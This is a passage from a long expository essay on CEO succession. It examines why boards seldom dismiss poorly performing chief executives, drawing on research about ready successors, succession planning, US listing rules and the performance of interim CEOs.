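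The studies also differ in what they treated as readiness. Mobbs looked for a talented insider, whose presence can tempt a board to act. Cvijanović and colleagues studied succession plans, which may improve the next appointment and smooth the handover but still leave the directors with no one to appoint this month. Both studies report that dismissals follow results more closely at the better-prepared companies, as the readiness hypothesis requires, but the evidence is clearer for a talented insider than for a plan.

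### Deputies by title, and industries of similar companies

A job title is a poor guide to readiness. In one version of Mobbs's statistical model, companies with a president or chief operating officer dismissed fewer chief executives. *The Presence of a Separate COO/President and Its Impact on Strategic Change and CEO Dismissal* (Yan Zhang, 2006) reported more dismissals where someone other than the chief executive held one of these posts, especially when the company performed poorly. Cvijanović and colleagues found no clear relationship between forced exits and having a president or chief operating officer younger than the chief executive.

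The results may conflict because the same title covers people in different positions. Some presidents are rivals to the chief executive whom the directors have come to trust. Others are heirs apparent with an agreed handover date, so the board waits for the chief executive to retire and has no need for a dismissal. A chief executive may also give the title to a loyal subordinate who would never take the top job over the chief executive's objections. Mobbs's measure avoids some of this confusion because people outside the company decide who gets an outside board seat.

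Successors can also come from competitors. In *CEO turnover and outside succession*, Parrino (1997) found that forced turnover was more likely in industries made up of similar companies than in industries whose members differ widely. Companies in the more uniform industries were also more likely to appoint a chief executive from a rival. An executive from a similar company can learn the business quickly, which makes a leader easier to replace.

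A board or a chief executive cannot easily choose how similar the firms in their industry are, so Parrino's evidence is less open to the objection that a successor was ready because a dismissal was already coming. But similarity also makes a poor chief executive easier to identify, because directors can compare the firm's results with those of close competitors. Parrino offers both explanations. His findings therefore support the idea that the supply of replacements matters, but they do not show how much of the effect comes from supply rather than clearer information.

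### What a dismissal costs the directors

Boards with a successor available may still hesitate to dismiss a chief executive because of how a dismissal affects the directors themselves. *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid, 2023), which Board Agenda reported on, examined directors who sat on several boards and had taken part in a dismissal at one of them. It measured how shareholders at the other companies voted when those directors next stood for re-election. The dismissed chief executive did not run those companies, so the votes there should depend less on the troubles that led to the dismissal.

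The sample covered 206 dismissals between 2003 and 2017, the 607 re-elections elsewhere that they affected, and 87,799 other re-elections for comparison. After a dismissal, the share of votes withheld from or cast against a director rose by 1.2 percentage points more than for other directors in the same industry and year, which is about a fifth of the 6.1% average. The increase after a bankruptcy was roughly twice as large.

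Von Meyerinck and colleagues then tried to rule out other causes. They compared the directors with others whose companies had been equally likely to dismiss a chief executive but had not done so, and the penalty was almost unchanged. The sudden death of a chief executive, which also takes up much of directors' time, had no such effect. Directors who joined a board just after a dismissal faced no significant rise in opposition.

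Many large investors, however, owned shares in both companies. The penalty was 1.4 points where this shared ownership was above average, and a statistically insignificant 0.9 points where it was below average. Von Meyerinck and colleagues expected this pattern because investors in both companies are best placed to see what a director did. But those investors may also have lost money under the failed chief executive, so anger about losses could explain part of the penalty.

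The penalty was 1.7 points when the chief executive had been in office for 3 to 13 years, and close to zero in the first three years. Dismissals brought a penalty of 1.4 points when they followed poor performance and none otherwise. Von Meyerinck and colleagues infer that shareholders punish directors for acting too late. Directors risk little by acting early, but once a poor chief executive has stayed for several years, a dismissal draws attention to the delay, which gives them a private reason to delay further.

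Shareholders did not use their votes to penalise directors who had been on the board when the failed leader was appointed and had left before the dismissal, though the directors who chose the leader might be expected to have the most to fear. Concern about blame for a bad appointment may still make directors hesitate to dismiss a leader, but if so, they seem to be worrying about the wrong thing.

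In 45% of the dismissals, the company announced a full replacement together with the departure. The penalty in those cases was 0.84 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was 1.51 points when the company named only an interim chief executive or nobody at all. Von Meyerinck and colleagues conclude that shareholders punish poor preparation, but the estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, having a successor reduces the harm that a dismissal does to the directors personally as well as to the company, and some of the reluctance that looks like self-interest would ease once somebody was ready.

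Directors will seldom lose an election because of a rise of 1.2 points, and the effects on their careers are harder to establish. Von Meyerinck and colleagues found that directors involved in a dismissal were more likely to stop serving on boards altogether, though some may have left by choice. Those who continued gained new seats for a few years, but at smaller companies, and had fewer seats after five years. Earlier studies that counted board seats had conflicting results. Farrell and Whidbee (2000) found that directors who stayed on after a dismissal were more likely to gain seats elsewhere, while Ellis and colleagues (2021) found no gain. The votes are better evidence because shareholders cast them, but they show only that dismissing a leader is mildly unpleasant for directors, not how many dismissals this prevents.

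### How much of the rarity readiness can explain

If the whole difference Mobbs found is causal, and every company without a talented insider acquired one, the dismissal rate at those companies would rise from 2.86% to 4.43%, or about 16 more dismissals a year per 1,000 companies. Celentano and Mello's simulations imply about 7 more per 1,000 from the savings that a succession plan brings. Taylor's model implies 110 more per 1,000 if entrenchment disappeared, meaning that directors faced no personal downside from dismissing a leader. On these figures, readiness would account for between 6% and 14% of the gap between the actual dismissal rate and the rate Taylor's model implies without entrenchment.

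That share depends heavily on Taylor's prediction that a well-run board would dismiss 13% of its chief executives each year. If the true figure were 6%, Mobbs's 16 extra dismissals would close half of the gap, and readiness would look quite important instead of unimportant.

The figure of 16 could be wrong in either direction. It is too high if boards promote a successor because they have already decided to dismiss, or if talented insiders mostly appear where the chief executive is weak. It is too low if many companies in Mobbs's other group did have someone ready, such as an able deputy with no outside board seat or a candidate at a competitor. To settle this, a researcher would need successors who became unavailable by chance. Von Meyerinck and colleagues used the sudden deaths of chief executives to separate distraction from blame, and a researcher could use deputies' sudden deaths similarly.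 If readiness matters, boards that lose a deputy this way should become slower to dismiss a failing leader.

Mobbs's figures show that the lack of a successor can't fully explain why boards keep poorly performing chief executives. When a company had a talented insider on its board and its performance had fallen to the 25th percentile, the chief executive still had about a 93% chance of not being dismissed in the next year. Many of those leaders were probably adequate, since a quarter of companies were doing worse. But boards usually kept the inadequate ones too, even with a plausible replacement among their members.

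## Why succession planning often produces no ready successor

Many boards go through succession planning every year and still have nobody who could take over next week. This is partly because a board can complete every stage of the procedure without establishing that any particular person is ready. The rest is due to incentives, since boards usually depend on the chief executive to train the candidates, and a good candidate makes the chief executive easier to dismiss.

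### The planning process

Directors normally begin with a profile of what the company will need from its next leader. They then assemble a pool of candidates, assess them against it and give the promising ones the experience they lack. A separate emergency plan covers a sudden vacancy, and the board reviews all of this about once a year. Large investors ask for much the same things. According to Cvijanović and colleagues, the pension fund LIUNA also wants companies to start the regular plan three years before an expected change.

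First Bancorp, a banking group in Puerto Rico, published its procedure in April 2010. It had hired Caliper, an outside firm, two years earlier to help develop the plan. In the first of five steps, the bank studied its strategy, competitive position and growth goals to work out what kind of leaders it would need. Second, it listed the abilities those leaders should have. Third, it rated current employees against the list, using formal assessments as well as performance data to avoid overlooking people outside management. Fourth, it gave those with the most potential feedback, coaching and a personal development plan. Finally, it carried out, monitored and reported on the training.

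These steps cover the profile, the internal pool, assessment and development. For outside candidates, the bank said only that it would ask directors, senior managers and recruiters for names when appropriate. It hoped the trained officers could eventually replace key executives, including in an unforeseen event, but the published steps set no date by which anyone had to be ready. Companies do not publish lists of named successors, so the bank may have kept a confidential one.

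First Bancorp's steps deal mostly with ability, which is only one part of readiness. An officer could score well on every assessment and still refuse the job or be unknown to the bank's lenders.

Developing candidates is the slowest part of succession planning. The search firm Egon Zehnder, which sells succession services, thinks a board needs at least two years, and preferably three, to prepare a strong set of candidates. By that estimate, a board that starts when it loses confidence in its chief executive is years too late. Celentano and Mello warn in *Why Do So Many Firms Lack CEO Succession Plans?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that companies caught off guard often choose badly because they have to hurry.

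Some companies also treat succession planning and training as separate activities, according to a 2014 report by Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance that Cvijanović and colleagues cite. The directors may then have a list of candidates whose current jobs do not prepare them to lead the company.

### What the emergency plan adds

An emergency plan can rely on someone who would not be a long-term candidate, such as a director who used to run the company. When Andrew Witty resigned from the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group in May 2025, the company replaced him with its chair and former chief executive, Stephen Hemsley (Wright, 2025, *Making CEO Succession Plans Stick*).

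Sudden departures are common enough to justify such a plan. Egon Zehnder studied 191 departures at 236 very large companies from 2014 to 2023 and classed nearly 30% of the departures as major disruptions. The causes included misconduct, poor results and illness.

An emergency plan does little to reduce the chance that the permanent appointment fails, but at the invented company a shorter gap between leaders was enough by itself to justify a dismissal. A capable stand-in could have a similar effect by keeping weekly losses low while the board searched. Boards that cannot spend years training a successor can therefore still make dismissal more practical by agreeing on who would take charge temporarily.

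### What American rules require

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires listed companies to adopt and publish corporate governance guidelines. Section 303A.09 of its manual (NYSE, 2016) lists seven subjects for the guidelines, including management succession. The succession guidelines should include policies for choosing the chief executive, reviewing their performance, and handling succession in an emergency or on retirement. The text does not mention dismissal separately, though a board could treat a dismissal as an emergency.

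The exchange introduced the rule in 2003, in response to the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. O'Hare (2022) explains that the rule requires disclosure but leaves the substance to the board. For example, a company that does not evaluate its board annually can comply by disclosing this, without explaining why. By the same reasoning, a short, general policy on succession could satisfy the rule. Nasdaq, the other large American exchange, does not require such guidelines.

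The manual still requires companies to publish the guidelines. Companies that list through a public share offering must post them on their websites no later than five business days after listing (NYSE, 2026). Companies with a controlling shareholder must also comply, but foreign companies may follow their home country's practice.

The rule's effect is doubtful. The share of companies disclosing a succession plan rose from 8.8% in 2002 to 27.0% in 2004, but Cvijanović and colleagues found similar trends on the NYSE and other exchanges. The rule may have influenced companies on all exchanges, or they may all have been responding to the Enron scandal and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the reform law that Congress passed in 2002.

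Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 14a-8, shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, but the company may exclude those that concern its ordinary business. SEC staff used to let companies exclude proposals about succession planning because the staff considered hiring and promotion ordinary business. The staff changed its position on 27 October 2009 in a bulletin, *Shareholder Proposals* (2009). The bulletin describes succession planning as a key function of the board and an important question of governance, so companies could generally no longer exclude such proposals.

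The bulletin gives the staff's view and is not a Commission rule. It also lets companies exclude a proposal that tries to micromanage them by probing too deeply into complex matters. A shareholder could ask for a written policy with a formal assessment of candidates, but a demand for names and dates might count as micromanagement. Neither the bulletin nor section 303A.09 requires a board to have anyone able to take over.

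Companies have resisted disclosing more about their succession plans, arguing that it would harm them competitively or interfere with ordinary business, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does CEO Succession Planning Matter?* (2016). The argument has some merit for names, because rivals could recruit the people on a published list and executives left off it might leave. But a board could disclose that it has an emergency successor, and when it last confirmed that the person was willing to serve, without naming them.

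### How many boards have someone ready

Surveys cover succession plans more often than potential successors. Cvijanović and colleagues cite surveys from 2009 and 2019 by the Conference Board, a business research group, and one from 2014 by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD). Murray (2022), in *Many Companies Aren’t Prepared to Replace Underperforming CEOs*, reports a 2010 survey of directors by the Rock Center and the search firm Heidrick & Struggles. Corporate Board Member's *CEO Turnover Spurs Broader Board Oversight* (2024) reports answers from 150 directors of American public companies. Wright reports a 2025 Heidrick & Struggles poll of executives and directors.

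| Year of survey | Reported by | Plans and procedures | People available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Cvijanović and colleagues (Conference Board) | 60% of S&P 500 boards discussed succession at least once a year | Not reported |
| 2010 | Murray | Not reported | Half of directors felt ready to name a long-term successor; 39% had no internal candidate |
| 2014 | Cvijanović and colleagues (NACD) | Most public companies had no formal plan; directors rated 17% as effective at planning | Not reported |
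| 2019 | Cvijanović and colleagues (Conference Board) | 71.5% of manufacturers and 69.2% of non-financial companies had a written plan | Not reported |
| 2024 | Corporate Board Member | Not reported | Nearly half of directors would turn first to an internal candidate already marked for succession |
| 2025 | Wright | 39% were very or entirely confident in their company's planning process | Not reported |

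Written plans became much more common between 2014 and 2019. The share of boards with a successor in mind seems to have been about half in both 2010 and 2024. The comparison is rough because directors answered a question in 2010 about whether they could name a long-term successor and one in 2024 about what they would do first after a sudden departure. Directors may also overestimate how ready their own candidates are. Still, the figures show no similar increase in available successors.

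Directors in the 2010 survey thought they would need an average of 90 days to find a permanent successor. At the invented company, a gap of that length would cost about $39 million. With a 30% chance that the appointment fails, the company would be worth $1,001 million if the board dismissed the incumbent and $1,000 million if it did not. The directors would have almost no financial reason to dismiss the incumbent, and if the search took slightly longer, dismissal would lower the company's value.

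### Whether investors value a published plan

Some public companies describe their succession planning in the proxy statement they send shareholders before the annual meeting. In *Does CEO Succession Planning (Disclosure) Create Shareholder Value?*, McConnell and Qi (2022) measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's return that the wider market does not explain, around the release of these statements. Abnormal returns were positive on average when the description was detailed, which suggests that investors thought the planning worthwhile.

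Companies that volunteer details of their succession planning may be the ones that gain most from it, so their results may not apply to other companies. McConnell and Qi therefore used the SEC's 2009 policy change, which led more companies to disclose their planning. They found that planning added value at larger, more complex and more stable companies, but not at every company.

Small size and instability help explain why some companies have no succession plan. A large group can train several deputies by giving each a division to run, but a small company may have only one or two senior posts below the top. At an unstable company, the requirements of the job may change before anyone has finished preparing for it. Boards of small or unstable companies could reasonably spend less on training and rely more on an emergency plan.

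However, share prices are only an indirect guide to readiness. Cvijanović and colleagues also found positive returns when companies first disclosed a plan, but noted that their test combines the effect of adopting a plan with the effect of announcing it. Investors could not see whether a board had a successor, and they may also have taken a good description of a plan as a sign of a careful board.

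### The narrow pool of candidates

A board without an internal successor could hire one of the thousands of executives at other companies, but boards seldom choose someone with no earlier connection to the company. Jenter and Cziraki's summary of *The Market for CEOs* for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020) covers every new chief executive in the S&P 500 from 1993 to 2012. Companies promoted 72% of them from within, and another 8.4% were former executives or current or former directors of the company.

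Jenter and Cziraki found that directors already knew more than 90% of the chief executives they appointed, counting outsiders who had previously worked with a board member. Only about 3% were hired away from the chief executive's job at another firm, so Starbucks's recruitment of Brian Niccol from Chipotle was unusual.

More recent figures look lower, partly because the definitions differ. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) classes 60% of appointments in 2025 as internal. It counts directors as external, but executives who joined from outside and became chief executive within 18 months as internal. The S&P 1500 also includes many smaller companies, which may have fewer deputies to promote.

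Boards may have good reasons for choosing people they know. Much of what an executive learns at a company is useful only there, and directors can judge a colleague better than a stranger. Directors may also prefer the familiar. Either way, an executive they have never met is unlikely to be a ready successor, and the chief executive has much influence over whom they meet.

### Why an incumbent may prepare nobody

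At the invented company, the board would keep an incumbent worth between $962 million and $1,064 million only if it had no ready successor. These incumbents have the strongest reason to avoid training one, although few could know that they fall in this range. A better incumbent would keep the job either way but would lose some bargaining power if a successor were ready.

A rough calculation suggests how large the incentive might be. Suppose keeping the job is worth $30 million to a chief executive, and that having a talented insider on the board caused the whole difference Mobbs found in annual dismissal rates, about 1.6 percentage points. The chief executive's expected loss from preparing such an insider would then be about $470,000 a year. When the company's performance had fallen to the 25th percentile, the gap was about 4.5 percentage points, and the expected loss would be $1.35 million.

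Chief executives can obstruct succession planning without openly opposing it. Egon Zehnder describes some who keep the board at a distance, so directors never get to know the internal candidates, and others who push for a favourite who resembles them. It also finds that the best-performing leaders often control the timing of their departure, and that their boards are less likely to have a contingency plan. These findings come from the firm's experience with clients, not a systematic count, but they fit Hermalin and Weisbach's argument that good results give the chief executive power over the board.

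Directors also contribute to the problem. David Larcker of Stanford told Murray that directors find succession awkward to raise because doing so suggests they are dissatisfied with the chief executive, and that personal ties can make them lenient. A chief executive can therefore delay planning just by letting the subject drop.

Standard advice about training candidates sharpens the conflict. In a chapter on succession for an NYSE guide, Spencer Stuart recommends that boards work with the chief executive to give senior executives contact with the directors and possibly a seat on an outside board. Mobbs used similar criteria to identify talented insiders. A chief executive who follows the advice therefore helps create the kind of deputy whose presence was associated with more dismissals.

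### Heirs who leave or challenge

A chief executive may prepare a successor in good faith and still lose them, because an heir apparent has waited years for one job and looks attractive to other companies. In *So Close and Yet So Far* (2001), the management researchers Albert Cannella and Wei Shen examined how the balance of power between the chief executive, the outside directors and the heir affected whether the heir was promoted or left.

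The heir may also try to take over sooner. In a 2002 article on power within top management, the same researchers described senior executives as potential challengers to the chief executive as well as assistants. An insider who is promoted after the board dismisses a chief executive may have helped cause the dismissal. An incumbent who suspects that a deputy might do this has reason to prefer one who is loyal or plainly unready.

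Investors seem to care whether an heir apparent eventually becomes chief executive. Shen and Cannella (2003), in *Will succession planning increase shareholder wealth?*, found that share prices generally did not react when a company appointed an heir apparent, but rose when the heir became chief executive and fell when the heir left the company. An heir's departure can reveal other bad news, such as a quarrel among the company's leaders, so the fall does not measure only the loss of a successor. Prices may not have reacted to the appointment because investors had expected it, or because they gave the company little credit for it until the heir took over.

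Boards try to retain succession candidates through pay. In the 2024 survey by Corporate Board Member, 70% of the directors whose companies used pay to retain executives said the companies also made special share grants to succession candidates. One director in the survey recommended having two successors ready so that the plan would not depend on one person. But the two may compete, and the one who loses has less reason to stay.

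### The crown-prince problem

Political scientists have long studied a similar conflict between rulers and their heirs. John Herz's *The Problem of Successorship in Dictatorial Régimes* (1952) describes the dilemma of a dictator who can name a successor. If he names nobody, his followers do not know whom to support after him, and their uncertainty can weaken the regime while he is still alive. If he names somebody, officials thinking about their own future begin to gather around the heir, who then has a following and a motive to take power early (the crown-prince problem). Because both choices are dangerous, a ruler may put off the decision or choose an heir too weak to threaten him.

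Later evidence suggests that settled succession often protects rulers. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Fewer monarchs were deposed where the crown passed to the eldest son than where a brother inherited or an elite elected the next ruler. Kokkonen and Sundell argue that an eldest son is usually young enough to wait for the throne, and that the elite can stay loyal to the ruler because they know who will reward them later. Stronger states may also have found it easier to adopt eldest-son succession, which would explain some of the difference.

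Modern dictatorships show a similar pattern. In *Countering Coups* (2017), Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found fewer coup attempts where rules governed the succession, and argued that such rules gave ambitious elites more to gain by waiting than by plotting. In *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021), Anne Meng linked constitutional rules on succession to peaceful leadership changes.

These findings do not refute Herz, because they mostly concern rules that the ruler cannot easily change, and the danger Herz describes is greatest when an heir depends on the ruler's favour. An heir whose place is secure can wait, but a favourite may fear that the ruler will choose somebody else next year, and so has a reason to act first.

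The analogy with companies is imperfect because a board can lawfully remove a chief executive. An heir therefore does not need a coup, and the board may welcome a rival whom the incumbent fears. But the difference between secure and insecure heirs may help explain the mixed findings about presidents and chief operating officers, since a deputy with no promise of the job has more reason to compete for it. If so, a firm timetable would make the incumbent more willing to train a successor, but it might also make the board slower to dismiss the incumbent before that date.

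### Paying the incumbent to plan

A board can try to offset the chief executive's incentives through pay. Brian Tayan, who works with Larcker at Stanford, told Murray that the best companies take talent development seriously and work on it continuously, and Murray's article suggests tying bonuses to it. On the figures above, the bonus need not be enormous, because the expected loss of $470,000 to $1.35 million a year is less than the $3.2 million a year that readiness was worth to the invented company.

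Tesla put a succession condition into the share award that its shareholders approved for Elon Musk in November 2025. According to the proxy statement, the award has twelve equal parts, which Musk earns as Tesla reaches targets for its market value and operations. To earn the last two, he must also help develop a framework for long-term chief-executive succession.

Musk could earn up to ten of the award's twelve parts without meeting the succession condition. The other two also require market values of $7.5 trillion and $8.5 trillion, and Tesla was worth a little over $1 trillion when the board proposed the award. The condition therefore matters only if Tesla does extraordinarily well, when the board would have least reason to dismiss him. If Tesla did badly, he would lose nothing more by having prepared no successor.

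A framework is also a procedure, like First Bancorp's five steps, and the condition does not require a named person who could take over. The framework may still be useful when Musk eventually retires. To make a dismissal more practical, a board would need to reward something closer to readiness. For example, it could pay out each year that the independent directors judge that a particular executive could take charge immediately. It would have to keep paying in bad years.

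### What a board can do without the incumbent

Boards have good reasons to involve the chief executive, who sees the senior executives every day and knows which of them make sound decisions under pressure. Outside directors may see only those executives' presentations. Cvijanović and colleagues found that the departing leader stayed on in another role to help with the handover in 57% of the changes they studied. They also list well-regarded successions, at companies such as Apple and Microsoft, in which the chief executive took an active part.

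The list is weak evidence because it does not show how often chief executives were equally active in successions that went badly. It includes Disney, where the board removed Bob Chapek in 2022 after about two and a half years. His predecessor, Bob Iger, had picked him and reportedly kept some creative control. Incumbents who know a candidate well can still choose poorly or make the successor's job harder.

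A board can use the chief executive's knowledge without handing over control. Directors can write the profile themselves, since they have to approve the company's strategy. They can pay a search firm to identify outside candidates and another firm to assess the internal ones, as First Bancorp did with Caliper. The pay committee can decide on retention grants. Directors can also agree on an emergency successor and review the choice each year at a meeting without the chief executive.

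Directors find it hard to manage a candidate's development because the chief executive normally decides who runs which division. They can ask for a specific move, such as giving the head of finance an operating business to run for two years, and later check whether it happened. If the chief executive keeps refusing without good reason, the refusals are relevant to the directors' opinion of the chief executive as well as of the candidate.

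Meetings between directors and deputies can also undermine a chief executive who finds out about them by accident. One chair quoted by Egon Zehnder avoids this by telling each new chief executive at the start that the outside directors will meet alone regularly and that everyone will discuss succession at least once a year. Egon Zehnder regards the first day as the only time when the subject is impersonal. In the United States, where the chief executive often also chairs the board, the lead independent director has to do this.

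Starting early also helps keep a possible dismissal confidential. Directors who wait until they have lost confidence in the chief executive must ask a deputy if he or she would accept the job, and the deputy may tell the chief executive. If the directors have asked every year as part of the emergency plan, they already know the answer.

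## What an interim chief executive can and cannot do

A board with no permanent successor can still dismiss its chief executive if someone suitable is available to run the company during the search. An interim appointment may do the company little harm, or it may delay big decisions for months. The outcome depends largely on how much authority the board gives the interim and how soon it finishes the search.

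### The first days

The directors meet at short notice and pass a resolution that removes the chief executive or accepts a resignation, names the interim and sets a starting date. Careful directors also list in the resolution what the interim may not do alone, such as buy a business or borrow above a certain amount. If they set no limits, the interim usually has all the powers the company's bylaws give a chief executive.

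The company must then change its bank signatories, because banks act only on instructions from people on their list. The company secretary sends each bank the resolution with the interim's specimen signature and cancels the old authority, preferably the same day. The chief executive of a listed American company must also personally certify that each quarterly report is accurate to his or her knowledge. An interim who starts in the last week of a quarter must therefore soon certify accounts that someone else oversaw.

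Some loan agreements require notice of a change of chief executive, and a few let the lender demand repayment if a named person leaves and the lender does not accept the replacement. An American bank that its regulators class as troubled must also normally give them 30 days' notice before a new senior executive starts, though they can waive the delay. Listed companies can't tell favoured investors first, so they usually make a public announcement and write to their staff at almost the same time.

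Meanwhile, a committee of independent directors starts the search. The committee can save several weeks if the board has kept its profile of the next leader up to date. Corporate Board Member's *Vanishing Act In The Corner Office* recommends that directors rehearse a sudden departure, with mock assignments for dealing with shareholders, journalists and staff. It also advises them to warn the chief executive about the rehearsal.

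### Who takes the post

| Choice | Speed | Knowledge of the company | Acceptance | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chief | Same day | Strong on money, often weaker on products | Lenders and investors already know them | May want the job permanently |
| Board member | Same day, if free | Knows the strategy but not daily operations | Directors trust them; staff may not know them | Colleagues on the board must judge their work |
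| Former chief executive | Days, if willing | Deep, but possibly out of date | Usually high | May defend old decisions |
| Outsider | Days or weeks | Little at first | Has to earn it | Few ties, especially if barred from the permanent job |
| Two people jointly | Same day, if both work there | Broader than one person's | Each brings supporters | May compete with each other |

Intel, the American chip maker, made its finance chief, Robert Swan, interim chief executive in June 2018 after Brian Krzanich resigned for breaking the company's rule against relationships with staff. Swan got the permanent job seven months later. *Appointing an Interim CEO* (2018), a study by the asset manager PanAgora, suggests that Intel probably had no succession plan. If an interim chief executive also remains finance chief, the same person certifies the accounts in both roles, and the company loses a check on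 its figures.

Starbucks also used its finance chief, Rachel Ruggeri, for the four weeks in 2024 between Narasimhan's departure and Niccol's arrival. Her assignment was much easier because everyone knew who would take over and when. Starbucks had earlier turned to Howard Schultz, who had built the company, as chief executive in 2008 and as interim in 2022. Roberto (2022), in *Failing to Prepare for CEO Succession*, observes that Starbucks appeared to have no successor ready either time, and wonders whether the board had been too slow to replace Kevin Johnson before Schultz's second return. A famous former chief executive can rescue an unprepared board, but directors who expect this may put off planning for succession.

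Joint leadership can leave it unclear who decides when the leaders disagree. In 2018 the retailer J.C. Penney lost its chief executive to another company and handed his duties to a committee. Its shares fell 6% in a day, according to McConnell and Qi, though some of the fall may reflect his departure. Formally appointing an interim chief executive doesn't guarantee that people will accept the choice. OpenAI's board named two interim heads within three days in November 2023, Mira Murati from inside the company and Emmett Shear from outside, and neither appointment settled the crisis.

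A board can avoid an interim by asking the departing chief executive to stay until it finds a successor. Gabarro, Gryglewicz and Xia, in *Lame-Duck CEOs*, found such drawn-out successions in 31% of their sample, with a median length of 143 days. Investors reacted worse to them than to prompt successions, and dismissals did not explain the difference. This option is seldom practical after a dismissal, because the board would be leaving someone it no longer trusts in charge.

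### How often boards use one

Estimates of the share of successions that involve an interim chief executive vary widely. PanAgora counted 798 interims in 10,537 American successions between 2000 and 2017, or about 8%. In *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?*, Larcker and colleagues found an interim share of 22% among 1,399 departures between 2017 and 2021. Interim appointments may have become more common, but the two studies also used different databases, which may not record short appointments equally well.

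Interims are far more common after dismissals than after voluntary departures. strategy+business' *Reassessing the Impact of Interim CEOs* summarises a study by Vincent Intintoli, Andrew Zhang and Wallace Davidson of 1,626 successions at large American companies from 1984 to 2007. Boards appointed interims after 93 of 351 forced departures (26%) and 37 of 1,275 voluntary ones (3%). The study left out interims who served less than 45 days, so the true shares were higher. Larcker and colleagues found that interims followed about half of departures with high Push-out Scores. Trouble with the succession itself raises that score, which probably exaggerates the interim share, but the older study didn't use the score and still found that interims were more common after forced departures.

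Many boards, then, dismiss a chief executive before finding a successor. This is evidence against a strict version of the readiness hypothesis, in which a board without a successor cannot dismiss its chief executive. A milder version could still be true, because these figures also omit the boards that kept a poor chief executive.

The best-known recent figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts non-profits and private companies as well as listed ones. *The rise (and risks) of interim CEO roles* (Umoh, 2025) reported the firm's finding that about a third of new chief executives in the first half of 2025 were interim, up from 9% a year earlier. Later that month, the firm's *CEOs Stay Put in July* (2025) corrected the interim figures for June. The newsletter CEOs In The News (2026) gives the firm's share for the same half-year as 15%, which is the safer figure and implies a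 much smaller rise.

Many of those appointments have since ended. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June CEO exits ease to 138* (2026) attributes 8 of that month's 138 departures to the end of an interim period and links them to the 2025 wave of appointments. It does not report what share of new appointments in 2026 were interim.

### Whether interim periods do harm

An interim has the legal powers of a chief executive but often hesitates to use them. Esade's *Why boards hesitate to replace struggling CEOs after interim leadership* describes one who did not want to hire expensive people or commit millions of dollars weeks before a permanent leader arrived. Senior managers may also leave because they don't know who their next boss will be. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2018) found in *Interim CEO and Corporate Long-term Investment* that companies in an emerging market spent significantly less on research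 and development while an interim was in charge.

The best-known study of companies' results under interims, *The use of an interim CEO during succession episodes and firm performance* (Ballinger and Marcel, 2010), found lower performance at listed American companies while an interim served. The effects on performance and long-term survival depended on whether the interim also chaired the board. This is plausible, because a chair who steps in already has authority over the directors and can settle disputes that a finance chief might leave for the next leader. Ballinger and Marcel concluded from interviews and press reports that boards treat interims as a "last resort", which suggests that many of the companies were in difficulty before the interim arrived.

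Intintoli and his co-authors separated the cases by the reason for the departure. After dismissals, they found almost no sign that companies with interims performed worse on quarterly earnings, return on assets or market value relative to assets. After voluntary departures, companies with interims had weaker operating results, but their shares did not do worse. With only 37 interims after voluntary departures and 93 after dismissals, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either group.

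After a dismissal, a company may improve even under a cautious interim chief executive, because it has lost a leader whom its directors thought poor. That benefit can offset the harm done by the gap in leadership. When a good chief executive retires and the board has no successor ready, the company suffers the harm without the benefit. If a study averages the two kinds of departure together, the result will not describe either one accurately.

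Evidence on the length of the gap looks more contradictory. Murray reports that operating results are worse the longer a board takes to find a permanent successor. However, *Worth the wait?* (Rivolta, 2018) found that delay after an unplanned departure was associated, on average, with stronger performance. Companies with volatile share prices, and those whose chief executive had been hired away, did worse. Delay mattered most where there was no succession plan, as one would expect if unprepared boards used the extra weeks to do work that other boards had already done.

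Another of her studies, *Does Lead Time in CEO Succession Matter?* (Rivolta, 2018), compared planned retirements with departures caused by death or illness between 1999 and 2008, and found lower disruption costs where the company had longer notice. This does not contradict the finding above, which concerns delay after the chief executive leaves rather than notice beforehand. It is better to prepare before a vacancy, but a board that has not prepared may still do better to search properly than to take the first plausible candidate.

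An earlier version of this work, Rivolta's *The Roles Boards Play in CEO Succession Planning* (2014), put the cost of being unprepared for an unexpected departure at about $136 million. It also found that companies recovered best from the sudden loss of a chief executive when their boards included both other executives and well-connected outsiders. One of the executives can take over temporarily, and the outsiders can find candidates. Mobbs's talented insiders may therefore make a dismissal easier even when the board does not want them in the job permanently.

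Interims were not assigned at random in any of these studies. Troubled companies are more likely to need one and may take longer to attract a permanent leader, so when companies are compared, earlier problems can look like effects of the interim or the delay. The companies also differ in size. PanAgora found that among the 3,000 largest listed American companies, those that appointed interims had an average market value of about $2 billion, against $6.4 billion for the others.

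### Interims who want the job

Some boards use the interim period as a trial. *Are interim CEOs just caretakers?* examined 1,936 successions between 1994 and 2014 and found evidence of this. In related work, He and Zhu note that companies such as Walgreens and Yahoo have used interims, and that a large fraction of interims win the permanent post. A trial gives directors better information about a candidate, but also gives the candidate a strong reason to produce good figures quickly.

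Chen, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Passing probation*, studied how interims respond, using 145 interim successions at American companies from 2004 to 2008. They looked for earnings management, meaning the use of accounting choices to make profits look better without improving the business. According to Accounting Today's *Study Finds Interim CEOs Tend to Inflate Earnings*, they paired 138 of the companies with others in the same industry that had lost a chief executive at about the same time but appointed a permanent one. The paired companies were also similar in size, performance and the circumstances of the departure.

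Interim chief executives did more to inflate earnings. University of South Carolina's *Earnings Management by Interim CEOs to Influence CEO Selection Processes* puts the difference in this earnings management at 35.7%. Interims with high levels of it were 6.1% more likely to be promoted to the permanent job than those with average levels. The advantage was 18.9% where the board lacked financial expertise and 3.0% where it had more. Companies that promoted their interims did not go on to outperform the others, so the inflated earnings were a poor guide to ability.

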